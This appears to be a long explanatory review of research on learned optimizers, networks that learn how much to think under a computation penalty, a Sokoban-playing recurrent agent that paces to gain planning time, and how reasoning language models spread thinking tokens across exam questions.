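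Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The inner runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and the outer loop used persistent evolution strategies. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. The optimizer reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps and also beat a tuned version of AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay.

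Celo2 avoids much of the short-horizon problem by not learning the step size. The network chooses how to distribute the update among the weights, and normalization then fixes the update's overall scale. The user supplies the learning rate and its schedule. Meta-training on short runs therefore can't teach the optimizer to shrink its steps too soon, although it could still bias the optimizer toward some update directions. Moudgil and colleagues report that an earlier version that also learned the schedule did not carry over to large tasks.

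This gives up part of the original goal. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each of the other optimizers in their comparisons, while VeLO set its own step size and needed to be given only the planned length of the run.

### Spending meta-training on the later steps

Huang and colleagues try to extend the horizon without adding computation. They point out that if every inner run starts from random weights, meta-training uses much of its computation on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state where an inner run reached its lowest loss, just before it stalled or diverged. The next run continues from that state with probability 0.8, so a series of short runs can reach much later stages of training.

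This made meta-training unstable when used alone, because the optimizer reached difficult late stages before it had learned reliable updates. ELO therefore first trains the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifts to the task loss. Huang and colleagues applied the method to Celo2 and a simpler learned optimizer, then trained two image classifiers for 50,000 steps.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50, accuracy | ViT-B/16, accuracy |
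|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple optimizer improved greatly, while Celo2, which already had a fixed update scale, gained about half a percentage point or less. Longer horizons explain only part of these gains. In a test on a small language model, imitation alone substantially improved the simple optimizer. Continuing from saved states improved it further, and this added gain was larger later in the run, as expected if the method reduces short-horizon bias.

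Huang and colleagues also compared their optimizers with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix roughly equal in size across directions. Celo2 with ELO had a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. Meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours on the same kind of tiny image tasks.

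Developers of the largest models still rely on hand-designed optimizers such as Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the language models trained with it.

The best optimizer also depends on how the budget is measured. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal amounts of data. With equal training time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half the training time. Celo2 uses the same type of matrix calculation, so comparing optimizers at equal numbers of steps may also favor learned optimizers.

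### An agent that rewrites the optimizer

Another approach avoids meta-training an optimizer. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent monitor a single training run and rewrite the optimizer's code during the run. The system, OPAL, draws on what the language model learned in its own training and carries nothing over from other runs, so it has no shortened inner run to overfit.

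On a small Amharic language model, the standard settings gave 83.48 bits per sentence on new text (lower is better), and OPAL, starting from the same settings, gave 81.11. A search over learning rates found a fixed setting that gave 80.89, and OPAL, starting from that setting, gave 80.73. On an image generator, about 100 decisions by the agent added $6.42 in model fees to roughly $510 of GPU time.

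The agent can still judge its changes over too short a horizon. In some runs it alternated between two learning rates every few hundred updates and compared how fast the loss fell under each. In the two-direction bowl, a test like this would favour reducing the step size too early. If the best schedule in the table began its decay at step 150 instead of step 300, the excess loss would fall from 0.52 to 0.27 in a single step, but after 600 steps it would be 0.023, about eight times as high as with the original schedule.

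In several runs, OPAL raised the learning rate partway through, whereas the greedy schedule keeps lowering it. The agent also had the full history of the run and general knowledge of how schedules work, and Bai and colleagues did not test how much each of these contributed. They ran most experiments only once. The gains were smaller on a short language-model run of 3,250 updates, where the starting settings were already highly tuned and the agent had less time to react.

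## Do networks that pay for thinking learn when thinking is worth it?

In small tasks that deduct reward for each computation, trained networks learn to think more when thinking helps. It is less clear whether they think the right amount, because few studies compare their reward after these deductions with the most that any policy could earn.

### Computations as actions with a price

Suppose computations are extra actions, each with a price, and their results arrive as the network's next input. If the network runs N computations and then takes action a, with true value U(a), training maximises

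$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U(a)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{cost}(c_i)\Big].$$

This is the objective of the metalevel decision process, where the results of computations serve as observations. The argument for Bayes-optimality therefore also applies here, and the policy that maximises this objective stops, continues and chooses as an optimal metareasoner would.

The earlier conditions still apply: enough memory and capacity, a wide supply of training problems, credit that reaches back from the final choice to the first computation, and training that finds the optimum. The penalty for computation must also be the same in training and in use. If each simulation is penalized by 0.01 in training and 0.05 in use, the network will think too much. One remedy is to give the network the penalty as an input. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), a paper on agents that try to reduce their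 own computation in Atari games, describes an earlier system by Budd and colleagues that does this.

An agent can have a reason to limit its thinking even without an explicit penalty. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses agents whose thinking delays their reward. Such an agent should stop thinking when another step would gain too little to make up for the discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, one more step has to raise the expected value by about 1%. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the environment keeps changing while a fixed planning program runs, so the agent acts in a different state from the one it started planning in. The agent learns how long to run the planner from the outcomes alone.

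In the examples so far, a simulation gives the network evidence it could not get otherwise. But if the network simulates with its own model of the world, the result follows from what it already knows. A network with unlimited capacity could work out that result in a single pass, so its optimal amount of thinking is zero. Real networks benefit from this kind of thinking only because their capacity is limited, so nobody can calculate the right amount from the task alone.

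### What a one-step learner misses

Suppose one option is worth 0.7 for certain, and the other has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One simulated success raises the estimate for the unknown option from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so a single simulation cannot change the choice. A myopic agent, which values each simulation as though it were the last, therefore takes the certain option without simulating.

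Two successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.75. They happen with probability 1/3, so looking ahead gains 0.05/3, or about 0.017, on average. The agent needs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so it runs 1.5 simulations on average. Looking ahead is therefore worthwhile when the penalty per simulation is less than about 0.011. If the agent may also run a third simulation after two successes, this threshold rises to about 0.0136.

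As the penalty for simulating approaches zero, the optimal agent's average approaches 0.745, which is what it would earn if it knew the success rate. The myopic agent's average stays at 0.70 however small the penalty becomes.

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never continues from a state where it should stop. It computes only when computing once and then stopping beats stopping immediately, and in that case the optimal policy computes too, since the same plan is available to it. The myopic policy can still pick the wrong computation when several are available, and may then waste effort on it.

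Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is exactly right when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. In the example, the first simulation alone adds nothing but the second adds 0.017, so the rule fails.

This resembles the short-horizon bias of learned optimizers. A greedy learning-rate schedule avoids large steps that help only later, just as a myopic agent skips a first simulation that helps only when followed by a second. The analogy suggests a similar failure in training. If every training episode allows only one simulation, the best policy in the 0.7 example is never to simulate, and the network will not learn what to do when it is allowed ten.

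Long episodes don't guarantee success either, because simulations raise the agent's net reward only after it has learned to use them. Suppose each simulation deducts 0.01 from the reward and the agent may run up to two. Even if it always runs the second after a first success, simulating raises its net reward only if it then chooses the unknown option at least 90% of the time after a second success. In the earlier example with a single simulation, 34% was enough.

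### Net reward against the exact optimum

Callaway and colleagues measured how much of the optimal value a learned metareasoner obtains. In their main test, an agent chooses among two to five options with unknown success rates. Before making one real choice, it can run up to 24 simulations, divided among the options as it likes, with a penalty of 0.0001 to 0.1 for each. This problem is small enough to solve exactly by working backwards from the last simulation.

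Their learned policy, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), estimates the value of a computation with a formula that has a few adjustable weights:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}=w_1\mathrm{VOI}_1+w_2\mathrm{VPI}+w_3\mathrm{VPI}_{\text{sub}}-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}.$$

VOI₁ is the gain if the agent decides right after this computation. VPI is the gain from knowing everything, and VPI_sub is the gain from knowing everything about the option that the computation concerns. The true benefit of computing lies between VOI₁ and VPI, so the first three weights add up to 1. Training tries different weights and keeps those that earn the most. In the 0.7 example, VOI₁ is 0 but VPI is 0.045, so a policy that gives VPI some weight can run the first simulation, which a myopic policy would skip.

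The table shows average reward minus the penalty for simulations. An agent that never simulates earns 0.5, and the last column gives each policy's gain over that baseline as a share of the largest possible gain from simulating.

| Policy | Net reward | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.6596 | 100% |
| Blinkered rule | 0.6559 | 98% |
| BMPS | 0.6535 | 96% |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 63% |
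| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | 50% |
| Always simulates as much as allowed | 0.20 | negative |

Hay and colleagues' blinkered rule plans several simulations ahead but assumes that they will all concern the same option. The deep Q-network, a standard neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action, did worse than the myopic rule despite having the right objective and over 200,000 training episodes. BMPS needed less than a fifth as many episodes because its designers had supplied the relevant quantities.

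The Q-network was an off-the-shelf baseline, so longer training or better settings might have closed much of the gap. The result still shows that a network can fall well short of the optimum on a problem this small, even when its reward includes the correct penalty for thinking.

Myopia matters less when the penalty for computation is high. In a simpler task, where the agent only decides when to stop gathering evidence, Callaway and colleagues fitted the formula to the exact value of computation. With a penalty of 0.001, the fit relied mainly on the value of perfect information. With a penalty of 0.1, it reduced to the myopic rule, which is the one-step gain minus the penalty.

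They also checked whether the time spent choosing computations cancels out the savings. In a hypothetical emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. BMPS took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation. It made better evacuation decisions than spreading simulations evenly across the cities did, even when the researchers assumed that each choice took 3.6 seconds.

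### A recurrent network that chooses what to think about

BMPS receives exact beliefs and ready-made measures of information. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) provided neither in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*. (This is not the Chen group that trained language models on bandits.) They used memory-based meta-learning to train a small recurrent network whose actions include computations. Each computation queries a fixed module, which returns a piece of information as the network's next input.

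In the first task, the network chooses between two or three snacks of unknown value. Attending to a snack gives a sample of its value with a lot of noise added. Each sample reduces the reward by 0.005 if the network stays with the same snack and by 0.12 if it switches. Each version of the network trained on 12 million episodes.

An earlier optimal model of this task predicts two sampling patterns, which appear in both the trained network's behaviour and people's eye movements. The agent should favour snacks it has sampled less, since their values are more uncertain. With three snacks, it should also sample the worst one less over time, because sampling is useful only when it might change the choice.

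The researchers then tested whether the network's memory encoded the beliefs an exact Bayesian would have. Simple linear readouts recovered the estimated value of each snack, the precision of that estimate and the snack currently under attention, all almost perfectly. Shuffling the labels as a control rules out chance, but not the problem Mikulik and colleagues found, which is that untrained networks also allow accurate readouts. The geometry of the memory is further evidence that it encoded these beliefs. Sampling a snack moved the memory along that snack's direction, and later samples moved it less, as they should when the estimate is already precise.

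The network's internal states also resembled recordings from the brains of macaques choosing between pictures, because both alternated between representing the values of the two options. We can learn little from this about whether the network stops at the right time, because the researchers made it take at least 15 samples before choosing, to imitate a rule in the animals' task.

In a harder task, the network plans a route through a tree of 11 places, each with a reward between −8 and 8. Each lookup of a place's reward subtracts 0.24 from the total, and the network can look up a place only after the one leading to it. It learned to follow the more promising paths first. This preference became stronger when the penalty for lookups rose, so the penalty does affect which computations the network runs.

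Some of the network's behaviour differed from that of the optimal models. It looked up places near the start more than once per trial on average, although an agent with perfect memory would never look up the same place twice. When the researchers added noise to the network's memory, it became more likely to return to promising places, so repeated queries may make sense for a network that forgets. The network also passed good results back up the tree more readily than bad ones, which had little effect on its choices.

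In a third task, the network had to imagine stepping through a loop of nine objects and decide whether an offer was worth accepting. It learned to imagine the next object in the loop 97% of the time, but it needed extra help in training. During the first quarter of training, the researchers penalised it for imagining objects off the path, because the reward alone made it hard to tell which simulations had helped.

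### Matching the pattern and matching the value

The main text of Chen and colleagues' study does not directly compare the network's reward, minus the penalty for its computations, with the optimal model's. The evidence that the network approximates the optimum is that its sampling patterns and beliefs are similar to the optimal model's. The two habits in the snack task concern which snack to sample, so an agent could have both and still stop sampling much too early or too late.

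One reason to expect a shortfall is that the training objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, which helps exploration. The researchers chose the bonus's weight partly to make the agent about as noisy as the people and animals. They liken the final weight to the temperature T of a softmax rule, under which the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(d/T), where d is the difference in their values.

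In the planning task, T is about 0.32 points after adjusting for reward scaling, while the penalty for a query is 0.24. If one of two options is worse by 0.24 points, the agent still picks it about a third of the time. With two snacks, T is 0.075 and the penalty for another sample of the same snack is only 0.005, so the penalty barely affects the choice. Each mistake loses little reward, but an agent trained this way should not reach the highest net reward however long it trains.

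The 0.7 example shows how poorly an agent's pattern of simulation can predict its value. Suppose four agents each face a penalty of 0.01 per simulation. One never simulates. The other three simulate until they see a failure or reach a set number of successes, which differs between them.

| Agent | Average number of simulations | Average reward after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Never simulates | 0 | 0.700 |
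| Stops after two successes | 1.50 | 0.702 |
| Stops after three successes (optimal) | 1.83 | 0.707 |
| Stops after ten successes | 2.93 | 0.697 |

All three agents that simulate would pass a test for "continues after a success, stops after a failure", including the one that would earn more by not thinking. Total reward can also mislead, because most of the reward here doesn't depend on thinking, so the agent that never simulates still earns 99% of the optimum. A better measure is the share of the possible gain from thinking that an agent achieves, which is zero for the agent that never simulates.

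A matching pattern is still useful evidence, since it can show how an agent decides and whether it reacts to the right features of a problem. To conclude that an agent uses computation well, researchers also need to know its reward after subtracting the penalty for computation.

### Paying for thought with time

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained recurrent networks to find a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 maze. Each episode lasts 20 seconds, and thinking uses up some of that time. When the agent reaches the goal, it collects a reward, reappears at a random place, and can return to the same goal for more.

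At each step the agent either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds, or performs a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, the network simulates up to eight moves using its own policy and learned model of the maze. The network's next input includes the simulated route and whether it reached the goal. Rollouts carry no separate penalty, but they leave less time for moving. A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it saves time overall if it shortens the route by more than roughly 0.3 moves on average.

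After training, about 30% of the agent's steps were rollouts, but these took up only about 11% of the time because rollouts are short. The agent did more rollouts when it was far from the goal and at the start of a new route.

Jensen and colleagues compared the agent with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated each person's thinking time by subtracting the usual delay for seeing and pressing a key, which they measured on mazes that displayed the best route. People also thought longer when far from the goal and before the first move of a route. When the researchers made the agent follow a person's moves, its probability of starting a rollout correlated with that person's thinking time (correlation 0.186).

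That correlation is well above chance, but distance to the goal alone had a correlation of 0.272 with thinking time. After the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation between the agent's rollouts and thinking time was 0.070, so the model captures only a little about human thinking beyond distance. Even a perfect match with people would not show that the agent thinks the right amount, because people may not either.

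Tests on the agent's own reward are more informative. The agent collected less reward when the researchers forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts but shuffled their timing. So the agent had learned to think when it helps, and a fixed habit of thinking 30% of the time would have done worse.

These tests don't show that the agent performs the right number of rollouts. In another test, the agent had to perform a set number of rollouts before it could return to the goal, and its routes kept getting shorter up to at least 15 rollouts. But 15 rollouts take 1.8 seconds, as long as 4.5 moves, so an agent that thought until it stopped improving could easily lose more time than it saved. Jensen and colleagues also report that the agent's routes were close to the shortest possible, but that benchmark counts only moves, so an agent that thought for too long could still meet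 it.

This task has no exact optimum independent of the network, because a rollout gives the agent no new information about the maze. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size used fewer as training went on, which supports the view that thinking makes up for the network's limits. More capacity or experience reduces the need to think, so the best amount of thinking differs between networks and changes during training.

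### Choosing what to simulate but not how much

Jensen and colleagues' agent decides when to run a rollout, but its ordinary policy determines what it imagines. The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) instead chooses each imagined move and decides when to abandon a line of play and start again from the present position, but it must take exactly 19 imagined steps before every real one. *Thinker* puts no penalty on these steps and adjusts the discounting so that they don't reduce the value of later rewards.

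The agent learned to use this simulation well. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get stuck after a wrong push, it solved about 95% of levels after 50 million frames of training, against 57% for the same learning method without imagined steps. It also developed its own way of searching, such as restarting its search as soon as an imagined move made the puzzle unsolvable. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 261% of a human reference score with imagined steps and 102% without.

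These scores show that a network can learn what to simulate, but not whether it learns when to stop, because it never has that choice. In Sokoban, agents trained with nine imagined steps per move did as well as those trained with 19, so about half of the 19 steps brought no visible benefit. In some games, such as Q*bert, where the player makes a real decision only once every five or more moves, imagined steps seemed to give no advantage, but the agent still had to take all 19.

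Chung and colleagues list the fixed number of steps and the large amount of computation among their method's limitations, and suggest more flexible planning as future work. Even with a stop action, the agent would have no reason to stop early unless imagined steps were penalised or further simulation made its choices worse.

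## Do agents without a thinking action still learn to buy time to think?

An agent that has no action for thinking can still gain time to think by making moves that leave the problem unchanged, as long as its network keeps computing from one move to the next. If every move carries a penalty, the agent gives up some reward for the extra computation, even though nobody designed these moves as a way to think. The clearest example is an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Chung and colleagues also used.

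### The agent and the game

Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network had no planning program and no model of the game, yet it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for the best network with built-in planning structure.

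In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of this agent and studied how it works. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three recurrent layers update each square's numbers using those of nearby squares, and the whole stack runs three times, called ticks, before every move. The memory carries over to the next move, so a plan can keep developing while the agent walks.

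The agent receives −0.1 per move, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level. A test run ends after 120 moves. The trained agent solves 99.3% of new levels like those in training. It solves 76.6% of a harder "medium" set, which Guez and colleagues built from levels that a weaker network had failed ten times.

### Evidence of a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues first looked for a plan in the network's activations, using simple linear readouts called probes. For each square, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. This probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

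To check that the network uses this information, the researchers also edited its activations so that the probe gave a different direction. On hard levels, the agent followed the edit 49% of the time. It seemed to resist edits that would have jammed a box immediately. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits to the agent's own planned path changed its behaviour only 7% of the time, so the plan seems to be mainly about boxes.

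In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) steered a similar agent through entire levels by editing its memory. Each level had a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The edits marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. With edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels.

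### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without probes, because particular numbers in each square's memory stand for particular directions. They then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a route. The network marks the first squares next to each box and target, then extends the route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, adding only a few squares each tick. At a wall, the values turn negative, and this spreads back along the route and erases it.

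Extra time helps because a long route needs more ticks than a short one, and the agent may have to move before the two ends of its route meet. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later behaviour steadily better. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such improvement in a network without memory, which has to compute its plan from scratch at every move.

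It is less clear whether the network compares plans. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that it generates several plans, predicts the value of each and picks the best. A probe could read the value of the whole position almost perfectly, probably because the network in effect counts the squares the agent has yet to visit. But they found no separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

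In the follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler kind of competition. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon wins. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. A route's strength does not reflect its length, even though every move reduces the reward by 0.1. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

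If the network doesn't represent values for competing plans, it probably has to use a cruder signal than the value of computation, such as whether its plan is complete, to decide whether to keep thinking.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box. Most of these cycles begin within the first five moves of a level. They suspected that the agent was pacing to give its plan time to develop, and tested this in several ways.

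The researchers first gave the agent free thinking steps, in which the network sees the same picture again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also replaced individual cycles with thinking steps, one for each step in the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length for training levels.

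Second, they compared the agent's plans during cycles with its plans at the same point in other levels, using F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed moves and false predictions. The average score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% in the other levels, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The score then rose 60% faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per move compared with 0.60 outside them.

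The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poor plan has more room to improve. In both cases, each move closes about 2% of the remaining gap between the plan's score and a perfect one. Pacing in a cycle lets the network think without committing to a push, but doesn't make it think faster, because the network gets three ticks per move either way.

An agent might also walk in circles because it has not settled on a plan. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent went right for three steps, came back and went left, which gained it nothing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle also worked poorly, so the network may not represent this.

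The third test helps separate these explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an added waiting action that carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. An undecided agent would have no particular reason to wait instead of wandering, but an agent that needs time should choose whichever has the smaller penalty. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, while the total number of steps spent waiting or in cycles stayed about the same. This suggests that the agent does most of its pacing to gain time to think.

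However, it is a little surprising that the agent did not think noticeably more in total when the penalty halved. An optimal agent should think at least as much, on average, when the penalty for thinking falls. More thinking may not have helped this agent much, or the delay may have mattered more than the penalty, since training discounts later rewards. The agent may also not have learned to adjust. With three training runs at each penalty, a small increase would be hard to detect.

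### When extra thinking helps

Guez and colleagues found that forcing their agent to wait for up to ten steps at the start raised its success on medium levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra steps. In Taufeeque and colleagues' copy of the agent, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, but performance dropped slightly with more than 16 steps.

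| Result on medium levels after six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but not solved before | 6.87% |
| Not solved, but solved before | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with more reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with less reward | 5.26% |
| Not solved either time | 16.50% |

The extra time mostly prevents hasty pushes. In the levels that the agent solved only after thinking, it had placed the first box about four steps too early without thinking time. In one of these levels, it put a box on its target and blocked another box's route. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for both.

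The levels that became solvable with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The benefit of extra thinking steps appeared mostly within the first 70 million training steps and grew a little more until 200 million. Over the rest of the two billion steps, it stayed about the same on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at judging when to think on medium levels. It may also have needed less thinking because it had learned more, as in Jensen and colleagues' maze agents, which ran fewer rollouts as training went on.

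Bush and colleagues found that the benefit of extra time emerged together with the plan. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps, those with more readable plans gained more from five thinking steps. Both could have risen simply because the agent was improving overall, so the editing experiments are stronger evidence that the plan matters.

### Does the agent think too little?

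A gain from unpenalized thinking doesn't show that the agent thinks too little, just as a gain from extra rollouts didn't for Jensen and colleagues' maze agents. We need to compare the gain with the 0.6 in penalties that the agent would have received for six steps.

The gain from the extra steps includes more than the bonus of 10 for finishing, because an agent that solves a level also places more boxes and makes fewer moves. Suppose the agent places a box every ten moves and finishes after 40, for a total of 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. When it fails, suppose it places two boxes and then keeps moving until the limit, for a total of 2 − 12 = −10. Solving a level is then worth 20 more than failing it, so solving 4.7 percentage points more levels gains 0.94. If we counted only the bonus, the gain would be 0.47, too little to make up for the penalty on the extra steps. The agent's training results roughly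 agree with the higher figure. As it improved, its average reward on medium levels rose by about 0.19 for each extra percentage point of levels solved, which would put the gain at about 0.9.

The comparison changes again under the agent's training objective, which shrinks rewards by 3% for every step of delay. If the agent finishes after 40 moves, the bonus for finishing is worth about 3 at the start of the level.

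| What counts | Gain from 4.7 points more success | Penalties for six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing bonus only | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| All rewards and penalties | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| All rewards and penalties, discounted as in training | 0.21 | 0.56 |

In the last case, the six steps also delay everything that follows, which loses roughly another 0.3. These rough estimates leave out two benefits of free thinking steps. These steps replace some pacing that the agent would have been penalised for anyway, and in levels the agent could already solve, they raised its reward more often than they lowered it. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of only 0.01 per move for the original agent, so the estimates apply only to the copy.

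So taking six extra steps on every medium level would probably increase the agent's return if rewards weren't discounted, but probably not under the discounted objective it was trained on. The agent also didn't train on medium levels. It already solves 99.3% of levels like those it trained on, so extra thinking could raise its success rate there by at most 0.7 percentage points. Even without discounting, that would add only about 0.14 to its average return.

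A better policy would think longer only on the levels where it helps. The agent's pacing is selective in this way, since it tends to begin when the plan is poor, but we can't tell from this whether it stops at the right time. A direct test would add or remove a few steps of pacing, apply the usual penalty per step, and measure the discounted reward.

### Larger levels

The agent's recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but its final layers accept only the 10 × 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with probes that read the next move from every square and combine the results. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training levels. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area or number of boxes of the training levels.

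Extra thinking made only a modest difference here. In most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped a little, and adding more did not help. One level needed 128 steps. The agent solved another with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. In a series of zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed every larger one, however long it thought.

The follow-up by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests a reason. When they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times stronger, the agent could hold longer routes in memory and solve a 40 × 40 level. On large boards, a route may fade before its two ends meet, and more thinking time alone would not fix that.

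## Do reasoning language models spend tokens where tokens pay?

The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 reward for every move it used to gain thinking time, but a reasoning language model usually has no penalty for thinking longer. It writes a long stretch of text, its thinking tokens, before it answers, and each token takes another pass through the network. In tests from 2026, such models wrote many tokens that didn't improve their answers and divided a limited supply of tokens badly between questions. It's harder to say how much of this is a mistake, because some of the tests are scored using information the model didn't have.

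### A reward that ignores length

Developers teach models to think at length through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses, for example eight, to the same problem. The program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in responses that score above the group's average more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. Developers don't specify how the model should reason, but if responses that check their arithmetic or try a second method are correct more often, those habits become more common and the text before the answer can grow longer.

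A correct response gets the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 5,000, so computation isn't penalized. The best policy under this reward keeps thinking as long as more thinking helps at all on average. Beyond that point, padding doesn't change the reward, so it isn't a failure of training. Thinking that turns correct answers into wrong ones does lower the reward, so it is a shortfall even by the standard of the training objective.

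In practice, long responses are penalized to some extent, because developers cap the number of tokens and a response that hits the cap before answering usually gets no reward. This may be one reason why plain GRPO shortened a model's responses in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026; not the Huang group that trained optimizers). The 7-billion-parameter model had already learned long reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With GRPO, its responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shortened from 3,871 tokens to 3,219, while accuracy went from 91.6% to 92.0%.

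### One budget for the whole exam

When several questions share one token budget, tokens used on one question are not available for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, built exams of 5, 10 and 20 competition mathematics problems, with 50 exams of each length. The model sees all the questions at once, along with their point values and a total budget of reasoning tokens. It has to maximise its total score, and may answer in any order and skip questions.

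The researchers tested seven models. They ran five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters themselves and used DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro through DeepSeek's servers. To measure effort, they split each reasoning text at its question labels and counted the tokens after each label. A question counts as covered if it received at least 200 tokens or the model worked on it in at least two separate stretches.

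| Measure | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Questions covered, average of the open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Questions covered, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
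| Questions covered, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |

The models mostly solved the exam questions in the order printed (correlation 0.68 between position and solving order) and put less effort into later ones. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models react to difficulty while working on a question and do not plan for it in advance.

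Neglecting later questions can be the right choice. Suppose each of 20 questions takes 1,000 tokens to solve, half a solution scores nothing, and the budget is 8,000 tokens. Spending the whole budget on the first eight questions solves eight, while giving each question 400 tokens solves none. If the questions look equally hard and carry equal points, the printed order is as good as any other.

If each question is worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, solving the first eight earns 64 points on average, while solving the eight most valuable earns about 98. The values are in the prompt, so a policy needs no foresight to use them. The near-zero correlation between effort and value is therefore the strongest evidence in the study that these models ration tokens badly.

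Fan and colleagues also compared the questions each model worked on with those offering the most points per token. They estimated the tokens each question needs from a separate attempt limited to 40,960 tokens, and gave a value of zero to any question the model failed there. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions the models worked on had an overlap of 0.59 with the best ones, the same as chance, and 0.76 with the earliest ones. The models used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed in the separate attempt.

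This comparison is less convincing, because a model cannot predict with certainty which questions it will fail. The estimates of token use also look noisy. The questions in these exams ran from easy to hard, so a model working in order should have picked questions that need few tokens more often than chance, but by these estimates the models did not.

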